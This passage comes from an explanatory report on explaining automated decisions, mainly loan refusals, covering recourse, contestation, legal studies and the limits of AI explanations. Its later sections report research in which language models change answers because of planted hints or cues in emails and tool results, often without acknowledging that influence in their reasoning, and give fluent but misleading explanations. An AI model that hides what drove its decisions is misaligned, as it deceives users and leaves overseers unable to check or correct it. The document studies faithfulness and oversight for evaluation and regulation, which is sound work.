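Internal checks can still be useful if the people doing them are independent. O'Shaughnessy describes US Federal Reserve guidance recommending that banks have separate teams challenge their models, with enough influence to bring about changes. Having to explain decisions to outsiders can also affect what happens inside a company. According to an officer of one lender, the US rules on credit refusals make developers ask whether they are comfortable "telling the world that this is what you're relying on". O'Shaughnessy adds that other analysts doubt whether the resulting notices help consumers much.

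Outsiders can sometimes bring about change without formal powers. In the Gender Shades project, researchers tested commercial face recognition systems without any explanation from the companies and found that the systems made the most errors on the faces of darker-skinned women. A year later, those systems were significantly less biased than comparable systems that the researchers had not tested.

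In a later paper, *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf and colleagues argue that someone must also hold the forum to account, because a regulator may stop asking questions. They give this role to the public, acting mainly through the courts. They also note that companies have a reason to avoid looking for problems, because a company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about. Requiring companies to investigate weakens this incentive.

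### What happens when every firm has to explain

Firms may respond to an explanation duty by changing their products and prices. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model a market with two firms. Each firm decides whether to offer explanations if it has the choice, then sets its quality, and finally sets its price. Leaving out a fixed term that is the same for both firms, a customer's benefit from buying is

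θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer values quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that does not suit them. It depends on the distance between the explanation the customer needs, x, and the kind the firm offers, e. It also depends on t, how much a poor fit bothers customers, and on ξ, the level of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

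Suppose t is 10, the firms offer opposite kinds of explanation at 0 and 1, and a customer is at 0.3. Without explanations, the misfit lowers his benefit by 3 at the first firm and by 7 at the second. If the firms have the same quality, the first can charge up to 4 more and still keep him. At ξ = 0.5, this margin falls to 2. With full explanations it disappears, because each firm's explanation now suits everyone, and he buys from whichever firm is cheaper.

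Full explanations therefore remove a difference that had protected the firms from a price war. Customers gain from lower prices at first, but in some cases the firms can no longer cover the cost of quality and leave the market, which harms everyone. When both firms use the same method, too much explanation leaves the model without a stable outcome. The paper counts this as harm too, although strictly it means the model makes no prediction.

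The findings are more favorable to regulation than the title suggests. In the model, a policymaker can mandate full explanations without these problems when β × t is below 4/9, where β measures how expensive quality is. Above that, the policymaker can require partial explanations. A mandate at a well-chosen level either raises total welfare or leaves it unchanged, compared with letting firms opt out. In one version of the model, two firms with different methods both voluntarily choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), which is about 97% of a full explanation if βt is 1.

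The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2025), judges policies by their benefit to consumers rather than by total welfare. It concludes that flexible policies do better than full transparency or no regulation. In a Carnegie Mellon University summary, Tim Derdenger, one of the researchers, warns against a single policy for all markets, particularly one that mandates full explanation.

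The model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to laws such as Article 86 of the AI Act. Every customer in the model buys from one of the two firms, so it leaves out people who are refused, whom many explanation duties protect. It treats explanations as a product feature that customers enjoy, not as a way to expose discrimination or correct errors. It also assumes that every customer prefers more explanation, although some experiments found that more detail lowered trust. Finally, customers in the model consider the level of explanation when they choose a firm, while a loan applicant usually sees an explanation only after a refusal.

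Other assumptions in the model favour explanations. Firms can provide them at no cost and without losing accuracy, and the model leaves out theft of the technology and manipulation by customers. Including these drawbacks could make mandates look worse, but the US and EU rules on explaining loan refusals do not require full explanations. The more useful lesson for lawmakers is that firms compete partly on what they explain, so a mandate can affect prices and quality as well as refusal letters.

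### Secrets, gaming and privacy

Firms also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. A provider that has spent years developing a model could lose its advantage if an explanation helped a competitor copy it. The earlier loan example showed that this is possible for a simple linear model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that people could reverse engineer more complex models given enough explanations.

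In their preprint, Mohammadi and colleagues said they knew of no research showing that explanations had led to such copying in practice. This is weak reassurance, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its model, or may not want to say so. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* points out that secrecy also keeps outsiders from examining systems that may be doing harm. EU law allows confidential disclosure to an authority or a court, which reduces the risk from competitors but means the applicant has to trust someone else's check.

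Lenders also worry that applicants will game the model. Suppose a higher account balance raises an applicant's score. An applicant who learns this could borrow $10,000 from his brother for a week, which would improve his score without making him any more likely to repay. Paying down his credit card instead would also raise his score, and it would probably make him a safer borrower. An explanation can encourage either response. The risk depends largely on how easy the model's inputs are to fake, so a lender whose inputs are hard to fake has less reason to keep them secret.

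*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) seeks explanations that protect both lender and applicant when the lender cannot or will not disclose its whole model. It warns that partial explanations can mislead applicants into harming themselves. An applicant told only that his income counts might take a second job and still be refused. The paper proves that recommending a specific action, including through counterfactuals, is enough to bring about every response that does not harm the applicant. The lender can therefore give useful advice without publishing its model. In practice, the advice must remain valid until the applicant has followed it.

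Affected people can have conflicting interests over privacy. An applicant may want to see how the bank treated similar customers, but those customers may not want him to see their finances. Even an explanation that names nobody can reveal something about the people whose records trained the model, particularly if someone requests many explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a hospital technician who repeatedly asks a diagnostic system to explain its results for the same patient. A hospital could limit how often staff make such requests, but this would hinder an auditor, who needs many explanations to check whether they are accurate.

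## Do explanations help people challenge decisions about them?

Advice on how to get approved, even if it stays valid, only helps an applicant who is willing to change. The refused applicant from the earlier loan example might instead think the lender made a mistake, or should not judge people this way at all. People often use "challenging a decision" to mean changing to get approved, disputing a mistake or objecting to the method, but each needs different information.

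### Changing the outcome, disputing it or judging the rule

Someone who seeks recourse takes the lender's rule as given. Our applicant scored 4 points and needed 10, so he wants to know how to gain 6 more. If he contests the refusal, he claims that the lender got his case wrong. It may have recorded one year of credit history when he has three, or ignored years of borrowing in another country. Or he might accept that the lender applied its rule correctly but object to the rule itself, for example because it turns away young people who would have repaid.

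| Aim | The applicant's question | Information he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | What can I change to get the loan? | Changes he can make, what they would cost him, and how long the advice will hold |
| Contestation | Was this refusal a mistake? | The data the lender used, how it led to the refusal, the standard that should have applied, and where to complain |
| Judging the rule | Should the lender decide this way? | The rule's purpose, its error rates and its effects on different groups |

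Information that serves one aim can get in the way of another. If the lender writes that an income of $70,000 would have been enough, the applicant may start looking for a better-paid job. But if he really has three years of history, he already qualifies for 10 points and only needed to see his file.

### How recourse advice stops working

Following advice takes time, and people's circumstances change in the meantime. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 people whose circumstances followed a trend over 100 time steps. They trained a model at the start and never changed it, then computed advice for 250 people it had refused and checked whether the advice would still work if they followed it later. The stronger the trend, the more of the advice failed, even when it came from methods that build in a safety margin.

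De Toni and colleagues prove that however large a fixed margin is, some trend will make the advice fail after a long enough delay. Giving new advice at the next application doesn't solve this, because that advice also takes time to follow. They propose forecasting the person's situation when the change takes effect, and choosing advice that works across the whole range of forecasts. This held up better in their simulations, but a lender would need a good forecast.

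Advice can also fail because applicants follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could therefore advise rejected candidates to get the degree or to post code more often, but candidates can use software to fake the GitHub activity.

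Suppose 100 candidates have busy accounts and 80 of them are skilled. Then 100 unskilled candidates follow the advice by installing a tool that posts code every day. Now only 80 of the 200 candidates with busy accounts, or 40%, are skilled. If the company interviews only people with at least a 50% chance of being skilled, a busy account will no longer be enough to get an interview once the company retrains its model. The people who followed the advice gain nothing, and the 80 skilled candidates lose their interviews.

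The problem comes from what the advice aims at. An ordinary counterfactual looks for the cheapest change that alters the model's prediction, whereas König and colleagues favour advice that makes the person qualified:

- Counterfactual: minimise c(x, x′) subject to L̂(x′) = 1
- Improvement-focused recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(L = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Here x is the person's current data, x′ is the altered data, and c is the cost of the change. L̂ is the model's prediction, L is whether the person is really qualified, do(a) means the person takes action a, and t is the advice's target chance of success. A master's degree teaches people to program, so a retrained model should still count it in their favor.

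König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid after a model is retrained if, given a person's new data, knowing which advice they followed doesn't help predict whether they are qualified. In their experiments, counterfactuals often became invalid after retraining, while improvement-focused advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings. But to give such advice, a lender has to know what causes people to repay, and most credit models only capture what correlates with repayment. Real improvements can also be slow. A degree takes years, which leaves more time for the kind of drift that De Toni and colleagues describe.

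Some advice fails because more people meet the standard than can be accepted. If a scheme has 50 loans to give and 80 people reach last year's standard, 30 of them will miss out. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a system to account for this competition and give advice that holds for a set period, so applicants can wait before reapplying. Its experiments examine a trade-off between making advice feasible and keeping it valid.

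All this evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so it shows how advice can fail but not how often real lenders' advice does.

### What regulation experts mean by contesting a decision

*Two Means to an End Goal* reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions, some of whom had worked on the AI Act or the ethics guidelines that preceded it. In interviews of about 90 minutes each, the experts grouped 40 cards showing ways to explain or contest AI decisions however they chose, discussed a real system, and commented on a map of 648 academic articles.

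The real system belongs to France's family benefits agency, which pays 13 million households. A model predicts which households may be committing fraud, and the agency selects about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Civil society groups have accused the system of discriminating against marginalised people. The experts had to advise both the agency and a fictional woman whom the system had flagged.

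Many of them thought people need an explanation before they can contest a decision, or as one put it, "contesting presupposes understanding". But they used "explanation" in two senses. A descriptive explanation covers how the system works, while a normative one gives the reasons for using it and for the rules behind its decisions. The methods covered so far in this report, such as SHAP and counterfactuals, are descriptive. They can show that a household's income pattern raised its score, but not why that should justify an investigation.

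The experts also pointed out that the agency may have followed all its rules in the woman's case, which would leave her with nothing to contest. The pattern across many households might still show that the policy is wrong. Some experts therefore put more hope in collective action, such as class actions or campaigns by civil society groups, than in individual complaints. One said the woman "doesn't stand a chance", because the model was biased against people like her and she could hardly change the characteristics it used.

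Better explanation software would not help her much, because the agency's model is already one of the easier kinds to explain. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as our lender's formula does.

When the experts sorted the cards, they often put the explanation methods into one clear group but scattered the ways of contesting decisions across headings such as "appeals procedure" and "auditing". They knew the courts well, but few knew the design research on alternatives such as mediation or built-in ways to request a review. Some worried that an agency that explained itself properly would be flooded with complaints. The researchers recommend using channels outside the courts more widely, explaining a system's purpose, and consulting the people affected before a system is built.

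These are the opinions of a small group of Europeans, and no one interviewed had contested a decision. The paper also cites two experiments with conflicting results. In one, explanations made people feel better informed but did not lead them to question the decision process. In the other, counterfactuals exposed inconsistencies in a system, and participants did challenge it.

### Legal experts judge the explanations of a refused loan

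*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in the law on automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts acted as legal advisers to a bank. The bank used a model that was right about 81.5% of the time, and it automatically refused anyone whose risk score was too high. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of a single refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals from a tool called DiCE, or a pair of rules from a tool called LORE, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other a route to approval. The experts assessed these explanations for two applicants whom the model had rated a high risk, one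 rightly and one wrongly.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could the applicant contest the refusal with it? | Could the applicant check that it was lawful and fair? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | Anything about this applicant |
| SHAP, one refusal | 8 | Opinion evenly split | Mostly no | Detail on each factor, and plain text |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no | How the bank chose these examples |
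| Rules | 4 | Equal numbers said no or were unsure | Opinions varied | The effect of other changes |

The experts themselves often found the explanations hard to understand. They also felt the explanations lacked a justification, meaning reasons why it was right to refuse the applicant. One said in an interview that such explanations mostly leave out the arguments a person would want to make. Another thought applicants could contest a refusal without understanding the explanation. They do have that right, but they would have to guess what to argue.

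The experts' answers were much the same whether the model had been right or wrong about the applicant. This makes sense, because an applicant checking whether the refusal was a mistake needs the same information in both cases.

State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They recommend combining an explanation of the whole model with one of the individual decision, adding plain text to charts, and letting readers open further layers of detail. They also recommend that explanations give the reasons behind a decision, be available in several languages, and be accessible to people with impaired sight.

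Only four experts saw the rules, so the differences between methods could easily be due to chance. Most of the participants were academics, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The experts also answered before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which was more favourable to counterfactuals than some of them were. The study measured what lawyers expected applicants to be able to do, and no applicant tried to contest a decision.

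### Can an explanation reveal discrimination?

One expert in the loan study found it "hard to imagine ways to enable an individual to assess discrimination risk", and said the counterfactuals had not helped. This is difficult because discrimination usually shows up when applicants are compared. Suppose one lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women with similar records, while another approves half of each. Both could send a refused woman the same accurate letter about her short credit history.

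A letter can still give her a lead. If it names her postcode as a reason, she may suspect that the lender is treating her neighbourhood, and the ethnic group that makes up most of its residents, unfairly. To find out, someone would need the lender's decisions on many applicants. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and argues that explanations are unnecessary for identifying bias because the distribution of outcomes is enough.

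Outcome data does not always settle whether a tool is biased. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores the risk to children reported to child welfare services. *Beyond Transparency*, by Pamuk, describes it as unusually open, with much of the data public, yet researchers have reached different conclusions about it. The tool's designers reported less racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant racial bias. Others found racial disparities in the tool's predictions and said staff had reduced them by distrusting its recommendations. One critic said the tool discriminates against the poor. Some of this disagreement is about which comparison matters, and data cannot resolve that.

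### Do people deserve reasons if the decisions are good?

Some philosophers think these difficulties matter little as long as a system is accurate. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before criticising it. The ethicist Alex John London points out that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a system that comes from a reliable process. Their standard for reliability is strict. A tool that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail it even with good test results, because experts know that faces are not a sound basis for judging this.

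The opposing side holds that people are owed reasons even if the reasons would not change the results. Kate Vredenburgh bases this on informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to know the rules to plan their lives, and need to know what happened in order to hold someone to account. Others appeal to personal autonomy or, like Seth Lazar, to the idea that anyone with power over people must exercise it legitimately.

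Buijsman accepts these arguments but adds two that should persuade people who care only about outcomes.

Buijsman first argues that good explanations would help people see when to follow an AI's advice, and so improve their final decisions. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so its accuracy can differ from the system's. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly stuck to their own answers when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, seemingly because the better AI led them to put in less effort.

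The second argument is that explanations help people correct mistakes discovered later. Organisations make better decisions over time when the people affected can dispute them and when someone has to investigate mistakes. Applicants can dispute the reasoning behind a decision only if they know what it was. Developers also need to know why a system failed before they can fix the cause. An opaque system can therefore produce worse outcomes in the long run than its accuracy at launch suggests.

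The first argument shows that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations provide what is missing. Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods bring little or no improvement, as Haag's meta-analysis also found. He replies that these methods also fail to make people understand the system, so the experiments reveal little about the effects of understanding it. That may be right, but a bank that has to send a letter tomorrow can only use existing methods. Buijsman does have some direct support from studies in which explanations made the advice easier to check.

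The second argument fits what the legal experts said about contesting a refusal, but it too lacks a direct test. Buijsman cites no study that measures whether explanations lead to more successful complaints or better decisions afterwards. He also admits that developers who know the cause of a mistake may still be unable to fix it directly, because often they can only retrain the system. He accepts that neither argument gives someone who cares only about outcomes a reason to reject an opaque system that still gives better results despite these problems.

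The accuracy argument is harder to make for lending, however. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but a bank cannot find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully check its model's accuracy. Even if it could, a model that judged 95 of every 100 applicants correctly would leave five with a wrong decision and no way of knowing it was wrong.

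Some argue that people are owed reasons for decisions so that they can speak up for themselves. But if lawyers who specialise in the subject cannot use a SHAP chart to check whether a bank's refusal was fair, sending the chart to the applicant does little to help him challenge it. The argument therefore supports a much more demanding duty than many explanation methods can meet.

Buijsman's solution is to keep opaque AI out of the decisions that need explaining. He describes a health insurer whose system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the employee who rejected it. In a Swedish breast cancer trial, a radiologist and an AI system screened each woman independently, and either could refer her for more tests. The screening found more cancers, and the final diagnosis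 did not depend on the AI.

A bank could copy the insurer by letting its model approve safe applicants and giving officers the rest, but some problems would remain. The officers would know that the model had declined to approve everyone on their list, which might make them more suspicious. If the model approved men more often than women with similar records, more women would face a second check and a possible refusal. Officers could give honest reasons for each refusal without mentioning the model.

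### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk distinguishes five things governments could justify about an algorithmic decision: the result in one case, the rule that produced it, the system's goal, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and its effects on society. Most explanation methods deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in public, in terms that ordinary people understand, and to face questions and sanctions if they fail to convince.

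She is especially critical of counterfactuals. They can help people get what they want, but they also give the state power over how people live. A child protection agency could tell parents that they would keep their child if they moved house or gave up alcohol. The parents could not check this advice and would hardly dare to ignore it. The research on recourse strengthens her point, since people might make such sacrifices and then find that the advice no longer holds.

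Another of her examples is a 2025 US policy under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoked visas. A student might learn from a counterfactual that she would have kept her visa if she hadn't used certain phrases. Other students would then learn to avoid those phrases, but nobody would find out how the government defined support for terrorism or how many mistakes it would accept.

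Pamuk's best evidence is the algorithm the UK government used to predict students' grades in 2020, when the pandemic forced it to cancel school-leaving exams. The predictions were based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to earlier years. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm was legal, so a compliance check would have found nothing wrong.

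It is hard to tell how much the government's explanation contributed to the protests. The students received their grades at the same time and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, so they might have protested even without the explanation. People who are refused loans usually don't know one another and have no such prediction to compare with the decision. Pamuk acknowledges that public justification works only if the audience is engaged and there are effective ways to punish officials.

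Her argument also depends on the idea that a government acts in its citizens' name, which a private bank does not. A regulator or legislature could still require a bank to defend its model's purpose and the model's effects on different groups. Our applicant would also need to see his own file, because he could not learn from a public defence of the model that the lender had recorded his three years of credit history as one year.

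## What changes when an AI system writes its own explanation?

A bank could let a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, read a loan applicant's whole file and recommend a decision. If the loan officer asks for reasons, the model will write some within seconds, in words the applicant could also follow, and nobody has to choose a baseline or design a chart.

When a language model explains why it recommended refusing a loan, the reasons it gives are more of its output, whereas a SHAP value or a counterfactual comes from testing it. The model has learned from human writing what a careful lender would say, so it can give sensible reasons for a refusal whatever caused its recommendation.

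### Reasoning, rationale and summary

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on everything before it. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can affect the answer. A rationale written after the answer cannot have affected it, although it may still correctly describe what caused it. Many products show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text, and this may leave out an important reason.

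Reasoning that comes before the answer doesn't always contribute to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may have to write out a long calculation to get it right, but it might be able to assess a simple loan file without written reasoning. Any reasoning it did write about the loan would then be a weaker guide to its decision.

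*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats a question. It warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

### Tests that plant a hint

Researchers cannot look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so they create cases in which they know one of the influences. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with multiple-choice questions:

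1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the hint counts as an influence.
4. Another AI model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 20, the rate is 40%.

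Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test in 2025. They found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size did not predict the rate well. Models acknowledged a hint about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time, a hint about the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a hint based on unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time.

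These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the average across all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question might leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

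The problem persists in newer models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports tests of 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, run by an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Anthropic had reported that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for such tests to be useful. In the new tests, those models still followed hints often enough, though less often than older models. The GPT-5.6 models were among the models that followed wrong hints most often, but their reasoning rarely acknowledged the hints.

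All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help. If the same is true of lending decisions, an improper influence would be hardest to spot when the decision looks right.

The researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning of the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. A low rate may therefore mean that the summary, rather than the reasoning, left out the hint. The choice of judge also mattered, since Claude 3 Opus found significantly less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same texts.

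### Influences hidden in a file

Loan files may contain emails and notes that suggest what someone wants to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on this kind of influence in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave the models questions along with signs of a person's preferences, such as their political views. Some versions stated the preference in a summary, while others included only raw material, such as emails or browsing history. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the model had looked it up.

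For every model, answers that followed the preference were less likely to include a stated decision to do so when the preference had to be inferred or came through a tool. The share of answers that followed the preference without stating that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages.

Suppose a bank's assistant finds an email in which a manager complains about lending to restaurants. The assistant then recommends refusing a restaurant owner a loan and cites his cash flow. The bank could tell it to name the source of every consideration, but this may not reveal the email's influence. When Gema and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction, the gap in unstated influence between tools and the user's messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated influence from the messages increased.

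### When the explanations are informative

An explanation that leaves out one influence may still reveal a lot about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

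(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% accurate with it, accuracy has risen by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also improved the predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

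However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, an inconsistency nobody could have found by reading the first explanation.

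Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of this in *Would this change your answer?* They trained two small models, each to predict whether a change to a prompt would change its own behaviour. Each model improved, but the other model predicted that behaviour just as well after training on the same data. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from existing models, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues compared predictions from models trained to make them.

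Training a model to explain itself in free text produced explanations that helped weaker models predict its behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The more reliable part of this research tests the model's behavior instead of relying on its account of itself. Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to edit prompts, rerun the model and record what changed. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread code that generates random numbers, making the same mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the mistake. A full investigation cost about $1–2, so a bank could afford one for a disputed refusal.

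### What readers do with a fluent explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how an AI system's written explanations affect people's reliance on its answers. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

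| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Had a follow-up question when Theta was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 71% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 13% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers is high in every row partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

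The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. When Theta was right half the time, people were most accurate with sources alone (53%, compared with 48% for explanations alone). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations with sources would have produced the best result (74%, compared with 69% for sources alone).

Visible contradictions also made people more careful. One of Theta's explanations said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not assign them at random, so differences between the questions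 may explain some of the effect.

Sources help only if they are good and people use them. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links in AI products, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click.

Theta's explanations gave evidence for its answers but did not describe how the model had reached them. This can be enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, because they can check the evidence. But an applicant refused by a bank needs to know why the bank refused him, and a good argument for refusal may not be the bank's actual reason.

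Readers often mistake an AI system's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. In interviews with 16 people who had used ChatGPT for similar questions, nine believed its responses described that process somewhat faithfully. Step-by-step text and citations encouraged this belief. The three who rejected it most strongly all knew a lot about language models.

### What companies show of a model's reasoning

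The blog post *What is reasoning* says that companies usually hide the reasoning itself, while models with public weights reveal it. The post suggests there is good reason to keep the reasoning separate from the answer, because the reasoning can be long and confusing.

Anthropic's documentation for developers states that the reasoning text returned is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary. Many models omit even the summary by default and return an empty field. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 never return the raw reasoning but can return a summary if the developer requests it. A bank that builds a loan assistant on these models therefore cannot read the raw reasoning, and its officers will see a summary only if the bank turns it on.

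OpenAI has also edited the reasoning it shows users. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes the company's description of an extra step in which the model reviews its raw reasoning, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. This makes the text easier to read, but users cannot tell what the model has removed. The reasoning itself may also be getting less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than its predecessor's was.

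### Could such text meet a duty to explain?

If a formula like our lender's refused the applicant, a language model can turn the computed reasons into a clear letter, and the lender can check every figure against the formula. That check isn't possible if a language model assessed the file, because there is no formula to compare the letter with.

EU data protection law requires an account of the procedure actually applied to a person's data, and US credit law requires the lender's specific principal reasons. A letter written by a model could meet either standard if it is accurate, but its fluency does not show that it is, so the lender would have to test it. If the letter gives a short credit history as the reason for refusal, the lender could change the history from one year to three, run the model many times on both versions and compare how often it recommends refusal. The lender could also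 change details the letter does not mention, such as the applicant's name, to look for hidden influences.

This test works even if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because it needs only inputs and outputs. Like the counterfactuals discussed earlier, it covers only the changes that someone thought to try. If the lender cannot confirm the reasons at all, it should not present the model's text as the explanation.

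If a loan officer makes the final decision, she might read the model's memo, check its argument against the file and refuse the loan because the argument convinces her. The memo would then give her reasons accurately, even if something else had caused the model's recommendation. The applicant would still need to know that a model had recommended the refusal, and Article 86 of the AI Act, where it applies, requires the bank to explain the model's role.

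### Regulating the interfaces of AI agents

The question becomes broader when AI systems act as well as advise. An AI agent might gather an applicant's records, email his employer and update his file with little supervision. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating what such agents show users and let users do. Laws already require unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails and accessible designs for people with disabilities. Requiring a stop button would also force changes to the underlying system, because the button is useless unless the agent can stop safely.

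From 22 existing systems, Feng and colleagues derived six features that a law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for stopping the agent or taking over
- a mode in which the user must watch while the agent handles sensitive information
- rules that users can set, such as when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that users can inspect and correct
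- a display showing whether the agent is working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, and whether the sandbox is still secure.

They advise regulators to start with features that companies have little reason to build. Many developers had already chosen to show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few showed the condition of the sandbox, so a rule requiring that would add more. They also recommend testing required features on users, in case a feature backfires, and preparing outside evaluators to check that the features work as intended.

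The experiments on reliance support the advice about testing, because a law requiring visible reasoning could make people trust an agent more without helping them notice its mistakes. But the advice about priorities may need updating. Anthropic now omits reasoning summaries by default on many models, so companies may have less incentive to show reasoning than Feng and colleagues assumed. They did anticipate that companies might remove popular features for convenience or under market pressure, and wanted regulation to prevent this.

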